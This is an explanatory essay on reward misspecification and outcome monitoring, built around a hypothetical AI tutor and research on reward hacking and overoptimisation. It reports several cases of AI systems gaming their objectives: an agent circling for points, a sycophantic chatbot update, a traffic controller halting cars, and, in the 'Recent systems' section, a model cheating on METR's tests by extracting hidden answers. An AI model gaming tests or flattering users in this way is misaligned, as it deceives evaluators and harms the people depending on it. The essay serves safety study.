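# Can long-run outcomes reveal that an AI system was given the wrong objective?

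## Objectives, outcomes and the gap between them

Outcome monitoring means recording what happens in the world after an AI system goes into use, and testing whether those results still track the score that developers trained the system to raise. It matters for AI safety because developers nearly always train on a stand-in for what they want, and the stand-in may be wrong. If it is, the results people care about should eventually fall short of what a good score led them to expect, and a growing shortfall could serve as a warning. This method is harder to use when results take a long time to arrive or when something else could have affected them.

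### Training on a score

Developers of a machine-learning system specify a quantity that a computer can calculate, and a training algorithm gradually adjusts the numbers inside the model to improve that quantity. Rudner and Toner's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2021), an introduction for policymakers, calls this quantity the objective function. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying things and receiving scores for them, it is usually called the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, the developers rate each response according to a set of reward signals, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The developers' intentions affect this process only through the ratings.

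Developers can sometimes rate a system directly on what they want it to do. If the task is to pick out the traffic lights in a grid of pictures, for instance, a precise description is fairly easy. But most tasks involve many goals, some of which conflict, and Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) observe in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that designers then fall back on something easier to measure or optimise. Their example is a recommender system, the software that picks the next video or post. Its engineers might want to improve users' well-being, but that is hard to measure, so they count clicks or minutes watched.

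Time is another reason, and the most important one for outcome monitoring. Training needs many rewards, each given soon after the behaviour that earned it. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, described a common remedy called reward shaping, in which the designer gives some reward for progress towards the goal instead of only at the end. However, these extra rewards can change which behaviour earns the most reward overall.

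The standard early example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a reinforcement-learning agent that played the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. People take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

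Anyone who watched a single race could see this failure. Rudner and Toner worry more about errors that show only over long periods or at large scale. They cite a résumé-screening tool at Amazon that was trained to give high marks to applicants who resembled the people Amazon had already hired. After several months, engineers discovered that it marked down résumés containing words such as "women's".

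### An AI tutor, and some notation

Suppose a company runs an AI tutor for secondary-school students. After each session the student awards one to five stars, and the training algorithm uses the stars as reward. The company wants students to learn the subject, and it checks this by seeing who passes an exam six months later. If it updates the tutor every night, it will have made about 180 updates before it has an exam result for the first session.

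| Term | Symbol | In the tutor example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: the rule by which a system chooses its actions | π | Which explanation, hint or problem the tutor offers, and when |
| Proxy objective: the score that training raises, standing in for what the designers want | P | The star rating after a session |
| Intended outcome: the result in the world that designers or users want | T | The student understands the subject and can use it |
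| Outcome measure: the recorded quantity that serves as evidence about the intended outcome | M | A pass or fail in the exam |
| Horizon: the time between an action and the outcome used to judge it | h | Six months |
| Correspondence: how closely changes in P track changes in M under the policy in use | ρ(π, h) | How well ratings track passes six months on, while the tutor follows π |

P(π) is the average rating that a policy π earns, and T(π) is the average learning it produces. Training searches for the policy π\* with the highest P(π). A specification error, or misspecification, is a difference between the proxy objective and the intended outcome that would remain even if training found π\* exactly. The resulting shortfall in learning is the amount by which T(π\*) falls below the highest T that any available policy could reach. Nobody can compute this shortfall for the tutor, because nobody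 observes understanding directly. The company has a second proxy for understanding, the exam, and the method consists of checking the ratings against the exam results.

The check is worthless if the outcome being measured resembles the objective too closely. Rudner and Toner give a human example. Senior managers want employees to understand a topic, so they require everyone to attend a yearly training session, which employees mostly ignore. An auditor who monitored attendance would find no problem. OpenAI ran into something similar in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. Among other changes, the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a reward signal. The trial before launch used aggregate metrics that included the same kind of vote, and the people in the trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and conceded in *Sycophancy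 in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

How closely a score corresponds to the intended outcome can change as a system is trained. The simplest measure of this correspondence is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of a simulated system, once for a version from the first 1 percent of training and once for the version with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower in the trained version, but it was still high in most of their environments, and reward hacking (raising the proxy score in ways that do not serve the intended outcome) still occurred.

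The tutor example shows how that combination can arise. Under any one policy, sessions in which an explanation came across well may earn more stars and also lead to more passes. This correlation can hold across students even as the tutor moves towards easier problems and every student's chance of passing falls. A company that tracked only the correlation would miss the decline, so it also has to track the level of M.

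### Wrong, or merely noisy

Star ratings are erratic. Students press the wrong star, or come to the session in a bad mood. Errors of this sort do not make ratings the wrong objective, and a small calculation shows why. Take the simple case in which a checker marks each answer right or wrong. Let s be the share of answers that really are right, f the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and n the chance that it rejects a right one. The average reward is then

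s(1 − n) + (1 − s)f = f + (1 − n − f)s.

As long as n and f add up to less than 1, reward rises with s, so the policy with the highest reward is also the best policy. With f and n both at 0.2, a policy that gets half its answers right gets a reward of 0.50, and one that gets 90 percent right gets 0.74. The gap in reward is smaller than the gap in accuracy, which slows learning.

The argument depends on f and n staying fixed whatever the system does. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) use this condition to distinguish noise from systematic error. A systematic error depends on the question and the output, so a model can learn to trigger it. They trained two language models on sums with long decimals and introduced errors into the checker. With an accurate checker, both models improved from about 20 percent correct to about 90 percent. Random errors delayed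 this improvement but had little effect on final accuracy. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy rose but levelled off below what the models reached with the accurate checker. When the accepted word was "python", the models began writing imitation computer code that ended in a made-up result, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

Wrongful rejections did much less damage than wrongful acceptances. One checker refused every correct answer written in English, and one of the models learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. The checker's initial error rate did not predict the harm. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer with one that accepted them on one side only. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start but produced the worse model. A survey showing that the tutor's ratings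 are usually fair would therefore be little reassurance, because the harm depends on whether some behaviour within the tutor's reach, such as praise or handing over the answer, earns stars without teaching anything.

The researchers planted these errors in a single kind of arithmetic and had the correct answers at every step. The company with the tutor has to wait half a year for its equivalent of those answers.

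### Three ways for a proxy to be wrong

Pan and colleagues sort specification errors into three kinds, and they explain each with road traffic.

- **Misweighting** means that the proxy contains the right considerations in the wrong proportions. Suppose a traffic planner cares about commuting time and also about acceleration, because hard acceleration raises carbon emissions. A score that gives acceleration too little weight will tolerate too much pollution.
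- **Ontological misspecification** means that the proxy captures the right concept through the wrong quantity. Congestion could mean long average commutes or low average speed, and the two sound interchangeable. In one simulation of cars merging onto a highway, a controller trained to raise average speed learned to halt its own cars on the ramp. The more numerous cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose. So did the average commute, because the passengers on the ramp never got anywhere.
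- **Wrong scope** means that the proxy covers only part of the area or period that matters. A city that finds it too costly to monitor every road may monitor the highways alone, and so push congestion onto local streets.

The tutor could have all of these problems at once. Star ratings may reflect both learning and enjoyment, with too much weight on enjoyment. They may measure whether students feel they understood rather than whether they did. And they come only from students who stay to the end of a session, and are given only in the minute after it.

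### Do ratings and exams come apart?

The example matters only if ratings are a poor guide to later learning. For human teachers, the evidence is mixed in the short term and discouraging in the long term. Kornell and Hausman (2016), in *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?*, reviewed studies that compared university students' ratings of their instructors with what the students learned. In earlier meta-analyses, the average correlation between ratings and learning at the end of the course ranged from 0.13 to 0.43. A later meta-analysis by Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez, discussed in *It's time to change the way we evaluate teaching* (KU Center for Teaching Excellence), found no correlation.

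The best data on later courses come from the United States Air Force Academy, which assigned over 10,000 students to instructors at random, gave common exams and made the follow-up courses compulsory. Calculus instructors with high ratings contributed more to students' results in their own course but less to their results in follow-up courses. A study of about 1,200 students at Bocconi University in Italy found the same pattern. Kornell and Hausman suspect that demanding teaching lowers ratings and improves lasting knowledge, though they call this speculation. In the notation above, ρ(π, h) was positive for a short h and negative for a long one. An administrator who checked the ratings against the end-of-course exam would have found no problem with them.

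The closest experiment with AI tutors used practice grades rather than ratings. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those with an ordinary chatbot interface did 48 percent better in practice sessions than students without AI, but 17 percent worse in a later exam without the tool. Anyone choosing by practice grades would therefore have preferred the ordinary chatbot to no chatbot, even though it lowered exam results. A second version, which gave hints and held back answers, raised practice grades by 127 percent and left exam results about the same as those of students without AI. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education*, the students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, which suggests that star ratings may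 be unreliable too. However, neither tutor had been trained on students' opinions of it.

A gap is not inevitable. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 770 high-school students, in which a reinforcement-learning algorithm chose the order of practice problems using signals of mastery from students' code edits and chatbot conversations. Scores on the end-of-semester exam rose by 0.15 standard deviations, apparently because students engaged more with the problems. *A Comprehensive Review of AI-based Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2025) warns that engagement and learning do not always go together, and that most evaluations of such systems are short.

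### The hypothesis and what it requires

The hypothesis being tested is that if ratings are the wrong objective for the tutor, ratings and exam passes will diverge, and people will be able to see this and interpret it correctly.

Measuring the gap between an objective and an outcome requires a baseline. Suppose that in past data, each extra tenth of a star in the average rating went with a pass rate one percentage point higher. Retraining lifts the average rating from 4.2 to 4.6, so the company expects the pass rate to rise from 70 to 74 percent. Six months later it is still 70. The gap is four points even though the pass rate hasn't fallen, so an observer waiting for a decline would miss it. The four-point estimate also depends on the past relationship between ratings and passes, which came from students of the old tutor and may not hold for the retrained one.

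Whether the hypothesis holds depends on four questions, and an unfavorable answer to any of them invalidates the inference from outcomes to objective.

1. **Does a gap appear?** Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies, and in their tests, which varied the size of the model among other things, only five led to a drop in true reward. A company with a harmless error, or with one that training has not yet exploited, will see ratings and passes rise together.
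2. **Can the company measure the gap in time?** A student who starts in September sits the exam in March. By then the tutor that taught the September session may no longer exist, and thousands of other students have used its successors.
3. **Can the company trace the gap to the objective?** The exam may have become harder. The tutor may have met a different population of students, which is a case of distribution shift, or it may have learned a goal other than the one its training rewarded, which goes by the name of goal misgeneralization. Each could lower the pass rate with a perfectly good proxy in place.
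4. **Can the company trust the measurement?** A tutor that discouraged weak students from entering the exam would raise the pass rate among those who sat it. So would one that drilled students in the examiners' favourite questions. Ratings and passes would then agree, and the students would know no more than before.

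## How optimisation separates the score from the outcome

Star ratings may track learning fairly well while nobody is trying to raise them. Once the company trains its tutor on them, the tutor's behaviour changes, and the relationship between ratings and learning can change too. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who published an early version in 1975. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later.

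The adage leaves open how this happens and how much damage it does. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, discuss four mechanisms, which they take from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The simplest is selection on noise. Suppose the tutor drafts many explanations and shows the one with the highest predicted rating, and suppose each prediction equals the explanation's true quality plus an independent random error. The winner will usually be good, and it will usually also have had a lucky error. If X is the quality and Z the error, both normally distributed around zero, then the expected quality of an explanation with score s is

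s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If quality and scoring error have equal variances, an explanation that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better in quality. The shortfall widens as scores rise, but average quality never falls. Seeing half the improvement it expected would therefore not prove to a company that its tutor was getting worse.

Quality can fall when training pushes a system outside the range of behaviour in which higher scores went with better outcomes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model (a model that predicts how people would rate a response) trained on data in which longer answers were better. Past some length this stops being true, but the reward model still gives longer answers higher scores. The score and the outcome may also merely share a cause. Keen students may award more stars and also pass more exams, but a tutor that earns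 extra stars by telling jokes doesn't make its students keener or more likely to pass. A system may also deliberately manipulate the score, though Gao and colleagues thought the models they used were too weak to do this.

### What the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. In one example, the designers of a content recommendation platform care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. The value of a state is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100 because users' attention is finite. Well-being is very hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective.

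The table shows an invented path through this example, starting from a feed with high diversity and well-being and assuming that no attribute can go below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout, but total value rises by a quarter and then falls below where it began, because each further increase in revenue lowers diversity by more. At the start, raising revenue from 1 to 2 lowers diversity by about 0.2 points. When revenue and engagement quality are both at 6, raising revenue to 7 lowers diversity by 2.7 points.

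The floor at zero limits the loss here. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. The first is roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The result holds whichever attributes the designers included and whichever algorithm the robot uses. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that economists have studied a human version of this problem, in which an employer rewards what it can measure and employees may direct their effort at the measure.

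The theorem applies to a robot that keeps optimising forever, but real developers stop. It establishes the eventual result but not how soon outcomes begin to worsen, and early optimisation may bring only gains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person can do better by replacing the objective at regular intervals as the state of the world changes. This requires knowing the state of the attributes the objective omits, which is the kind of information outcome monitoring is meant to supply.

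### How rarely one reward can replace another

Perhaps the designers could find an incomplete objective that is safe however the training goes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a pair of rewards as hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the first reward and lower the second. If the proxy and the true reward are not a hackable pair, a change of policy that raises the proxy never lowers the true reward.

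Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner.

- If the owner rewards the robot for the attic and the bedroom and forgets the kitchen, the pair is unhackable. No choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy and is worth less to the owner.
- If the owner rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy, and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

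Ignoring differences in importance is also safe only in some cases. A proxy that counts every room as 1 is safe if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, even though they are worth only 2.5.

The safe cases depend on the robot making definite choices. In the first case, where the owner forgot the kitchen, a robot that can act at random might follow either of two policies. One cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, for an expected 0.6 on the proxy and 0.6 to the owner. The other cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen, for an expected 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 to the owner. The first policy scores higher on the proxy but is worse for the owner.

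Skalse and colleagues prove that if every randomised policy is available, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or the two rank all policies identically. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Randomising allows small changes to those frequencies, and unless one of those conditions holds, some small change raises one reward and lowers the other.

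Language models pick their words from a probability distribution, so they are closer to the randomising robot than to the definite one. Still, the theorem is of little use to a monitoring team, because it puts nearly every imperfect proxy in the same class, including those that training will never exploit. Skalse and colleagues describe their definitions as conservative. A developer can assume that its proxy is hackable in this sense, but it still needs to know whether training leads to policies that are worse than the one it started from.

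### Correlation belongs to a policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking by comparison with a reference policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reward training. A score counts as a proxy if its correlation with the true reward, r, is positive across the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

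Designers can choose bad proxies in good faith. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Pan and colleagues' merging-traffic controller ended up stopping cars indefinitely on a ramp. Ordinary drivers hardly ever do this, so data on their driving contain almost nothing about the case in which the relationship fails.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five settings. Traffic, a simulated pandemic and insulin dosing came from Pan and colleagues' work. The fourth was a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes look watered. The fifth was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train a language model to raise the predicted score. A larger reward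 model supplied the true reward there. In all five settings, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs; higher is better, and the units differ between rows.

| Setting | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
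| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | not run |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In every row, training on the proxy did worse than no training. Laidlaw and colleagues left one cell empty because a language model could, with enough optimisation, hack the larger reward model as well.

They also prove a limit on the harm. Measure both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let χ² (chi-squared divergence) stand for how far the new policy's situations and actions have moved from the old ones, with 0 meaning no change. Then, as long as the new policy does nothing that the old one never did,

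true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

If r = 0.8, which most people would consider a strong correlation, and the proxy has risen by 1 with χ² at 1.44, the true reward has risen by at least 0.35. If further training lifts the proxy gain to 1.5 but raises χ² to 9, the lower bound falls to about −0.4, so the formula no longer rules out harm even though the proxy has improved. A company that measured the correlation on last year's tutor can rely on it only while this year's tutor behaves similarly.

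In all five settings, the best form of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy produced a better policy than the reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition to prove that a proxy corrected by its method is not hackable, and notes that this definition is less strict than the one Skalse and colleagues use.

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking is also less strict than a monitoring team might want. If the tutor's pass rate stays at 70 percent when higher ratings should have raised it to 74, the company has a four-point gap to explain. But this would not count as reward hacking under the definition, because the pass rate has not fallen below the reference.

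### The overoptimisation curves

None of this theory predicts how much training is too much. Gao and colleagues tried to measure it in 2022, using GPT-3 language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of responses. They then optimised against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

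Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had gone by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. Each response the optimised policy produces has one probability under that policy and another under the starting policy. The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over those responses. It is 0 if the policy hasn't changed, and about 2.3 if every response the optimised policy produces is ten times as likely as it was under the starting policy.

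One of their two methods of optimisation was best-of-n sampling: the model writes n responses, and the proxy's favourite is the one that counts. The KL divergence is then ln n − (n − 1)/n. With the gold score set to 0 at the start, it followed the curve

T = d(a − b × d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The first term is the early benefit of optimisation, and the second is the harm that overtakes it.

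Suppose a = 1, b = 0.25, and the proxy score rises by one point for each unit of d. These numbers are invented, though Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually rose in roughly a straight line.

| d | Responses to choose from (n) | Proxy score | True reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | about 150 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
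| 4 | about 24 million | 4 | 0 | 4 |

True reward peaks at d = 2 and falls back to zero at d = 4, while the proxy keeps rising. The gap between them opens well before the peak, so a company that knew what outcome to expect at a given proxy score could notice the gap at d = 1, while the outcome was still improving. If it waited for the outcome to fall, it would have to go past d = 2. Knowing the level of the outcome would not help much either, because true reward is 0.75 both before and after the peak.

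For reinforcement learning the curve was

T = d(a − b × ln d).

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where ln d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero where ln d = a/b, so it returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times the distance of its peak, whatever the constants are. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak. The constants differ between the methods, and reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for the same effect, so a given d does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both. The reinforcement learning formula also fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

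Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the prediction held. Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of b, so optimisation could go further before doing harm. More comparison data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence during reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depended on their training settings, and Laidlaw and colleagues later reported better results for penalties.

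Later work has found the same rise and fall in direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the true reward and found that the reinforcement-learning curve fitted well. A quadratic in d, the shape used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is probably less certain than the general shape.

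The more serious reservation is that the experiments treated the gold model's scores as the truth. The gold model can't be helped or harmed by a response, and nobody checked whether the responses it scored highly were good for anyone. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments cover the gap between a reward model and the judgements it learned from, but not the gap between those judgements and what people actually want, which is the one outcome monitoring is mostly about.

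### More data, and fresher data

How far can a developer safely go with a given amount of feedback? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, took up this question, which Gao and colleagues had left without a clear formula. They imagine a large set of possible responses whose qualities are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a dataset of M comparisons between pairs of them. If K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of responses that are relevant to any given prompt, the improvement over the starting policy is at most

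σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The two parts of the minimum correspond to two limits on improvement. A policy that stays close to its starting point can't take full advantage of what the data show about quality, while one that moves further than the data justify is choosing among responses without information about their quality. The permitted divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and raises the achievable improvement by only about 40 percent.

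Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in performance. The judge was again a model, and the comparisons came from the same reward that the researchers wanted to raise. More comparisons bring a proxy closer to whatever the judge rewards, so if the judges are students awarding stars, the tutor will become better at earning stars. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, reaches a similar conclusion from economic theory. Training on human feedback raises quality when the learned reward is aligned with it, and can amplify the error when it isn't.

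Fresh feedback can help more than additional old feedback because it covers the behaviour that training has produced since. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of training a new reward model after each stage. If a developer covers a distance d in k equal stages instead of one, the true reward at the end is higher by b × d × ln k. This estimate assumes that the constants stay the same from one stage to the next and that the distances add up. Retraining also does not reduce the shortfall from selection on noise. Even so, the estimate suggests that a long horizon limits the benefit by allowing fewer stages. The tutor company can collect new stars every night and go through hundreds of stages a year, but a six-month exam gives it new evidence about learning only about twice a year.

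### Sudden drops

Gao's curves are smooth, which should make problems easier to anticipate. In the same year, Pan and colleagues ran experiments using traffic, the pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks of increasing size on each of nine proxies, multiplying the number of parameters by between a hundred and ten thousand. Under four of the five proxies that reduced true reward, the fall was sudden and came at a size where the policy began to behave in a qualitatively different way. These sudden changes, which Pan and colleagues call phase transitions, are harder to anticipate.

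In the clearest case, the traffic controller, smaller networks merged their cars onto the highway and slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones learned to stop merging. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy included public health and the economy but left out the political damage caused by restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before there was much sign of infection, and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. This policy scored very well on the proxy, but a real government that tried it might have faced unrest.

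In the insulin case the decline was gradual. It also depended on whose objective counted as the true one, because a score is misspecified only relative to what somebody wants. Pan and colleagues took the standpoint of a patient with little money, with health risk as the proxy and treatment cost as the true reward. Larger networks reduced the risk but gave more insulin, which made treatment more expensive. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritised saving money on insulin.

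Pan and colleagues varied other things that make a system more capable. When they let the traffic controller choose its acceleration more finely, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed about the same, so monitoring the proxy alone would not have revealed the decline. They also found that a proxy that does no harm as networks grow can still do harm with longer training. One of the Riverraid proxies, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, was among the four that did no harm in larger networks, but when the researchers trained an agent on it for longer, true reward rose at first and then fell.

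Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores in language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. They had expected the larger model to overoptimise faster. This doesn't directly conflict with Pan and colleagues' result. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, both already trained on a great deal of text, and measured the quality of single responses. Pan and colleagues covered a much wider range of sizes, in simulations where an action changes what happens next. A system that acts over many steps, as a tutor does over a school year, is more like the simulations in that respect.

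### Two monitoring strategies that fail

Suppose the tutor company calculates the correlation between ratings and exam results every semester and plans to investigate if it drops. This check would have missed most of the problems in Pan and colleagues' experiments, because the correlation between the proxy and the true objective was still strongly positive in most cases after training. It was negative only for the traffic proxy that replaced commuting time with speed.

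Correlation is somewhat informative, since the pairs with very high correlation showed no hacking and those with negative correlation showed the most. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the correlation broke down after training in all their settings. Their results may differ from those of Pan and colleagues partly because they correlated rewards across individual situations and actions, while Pan and colleagues correlated totals across whole runs. If so, the company is in the worse position, because an exam result is a total for a whole semester and can't be divided among the sessions that produced it. The company should treat a high correlation as weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

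The company might instead plot pass rates against the size of the model, or the amount of training, and extend the line. This would have worked for Gao's best-of-n experiments but failed for four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies, where there was little sign of the drop in the earlier trend. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating trends is not enough, and proposed a benchmark for spotting bad policies from their behaviour. Outcome monitoring therefore needs new data for each version, because even a long series of good results from earlier versions does not show that the new one is still doing the same kind of thing.

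### Recent systems

The 2022 experiments are out of date as evidence about AI capabilities. They used small networks in simulators, and language models that could not plan ways round a test. Current models can, and a measurement from June 2026 gives a rough idea of how much difference that ability makes.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. The model completed some of them by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained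 the expected answer. In others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests would check. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
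| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative, and 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can measure reliably. Even so, the same model on the same tasks gets an estimate more than twenty times higher if passing is all that counts.

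This was a test of ability, and METR did not trace the cheating to an error in OpenAI's training objective. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions also affect how often models cheat. But the case resembles the theory in one important respect. Passing the tests is a good proxy for solving the task when a programmer cannot find the hidden tests, but it became a poor one because the model could. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its competitors, and it had examined the attempts closely enough to know which successes to doubt. If it had recorded only passes and failures, it would have had the figure of over 270 hours and no way to correct it.

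## Measuring outcomes that arrive late

In September, a company that has just retrained its AI tutor wants to know whether more of its students will pass an exam in March. By March some of them will have dropped the subject or moved to another school. Those who sit the exam will have had help from teachers, parents and revision guides as well as the tutor.

Online platforms have a lot of experience with this problem. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities. Their standard case is a change to the algorithm that ranks posts or videos. The platform has seven days of clicks and return visits, and wants to know how many people will be using it daily in six months. Large platforms run at least 10,000 randomised experiments a year, most of them for two weeks or less, and couldn't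 run them all for six months. Sigerson and colleagues note that chatbot developers may face a similar problem when they adjust a model or its instructions.

Apart from simulating the later outcome, the company has two main options. It can predict exam results from early measurements, or keep a random group of students on the old tutor and wait for the exam results.

### Predicting the outcome from early measurements

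Statisticians call an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome a surrogate. Cancer researchers use tumour size as a surrogate for survival, and the tutor company might use a quiz after one month. A surrogate obviously has to correlate with the outcome, but in 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a much stricter test. Let W record which tutor a student had, S the quiz score and M the exam result. The quiz meets Prentice's criterion if

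M is independent of W, given S.

This means that once the company knows a student's quiz score, knowing which tutor the student had doesn't improve its prediction of the exam result. Two students who scored 60 on the quiz should have the same chance of passing, whichever tutor they used. If those with the new tutor pass less often, the tutor affects exam results in some way that the quiz doesn't measure.

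A single measurement will rarely meet this standard, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several. The method uses two datasets. One comes from an experiment in which the company randomly assigns students to the old or new tutor and records the early measurements, but has no exam results yet. The other comes from past students, for whom the company has both the early measurements and the exam results. The calculation has three steps.

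1. Using the past students, estimate the average exam result for each combination of early measurements s and background characteristics c. This estimate is the surrogate index: μ(s, c) = E[M | S = s, C = c].
2. Use μ to predict an exam result for every student in the experiment.
3. Compare the average predictions: effect = E[μ(S, C) | new tutor] − E[μ(S, C) | old tutor]. If the groups differ in background, adjust for that too.

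Suppose that among past students, the pass rate was 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra quiz point and 2 percentage points higher for each extra hour of weekly practice. In the experiment, the new tutor raises quiz scores by 5 points but reduces practice by half an hour a week. The predicted increase in the pass rate is 5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 percentage points, and the company can calculate this five months before the exam.

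The prediction is correct under three assumptions. The two groups must be comparable at the start, which random assignment ensures. The early measurements must together meet Prentice's criterion. And the relationship between those measurements and exam results must be the same in the experiment as it was among past students, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. The two datasets can't show whether Prentice's criterion and comparability hold, because neither contains students with both a recorded tutor and an exam result.

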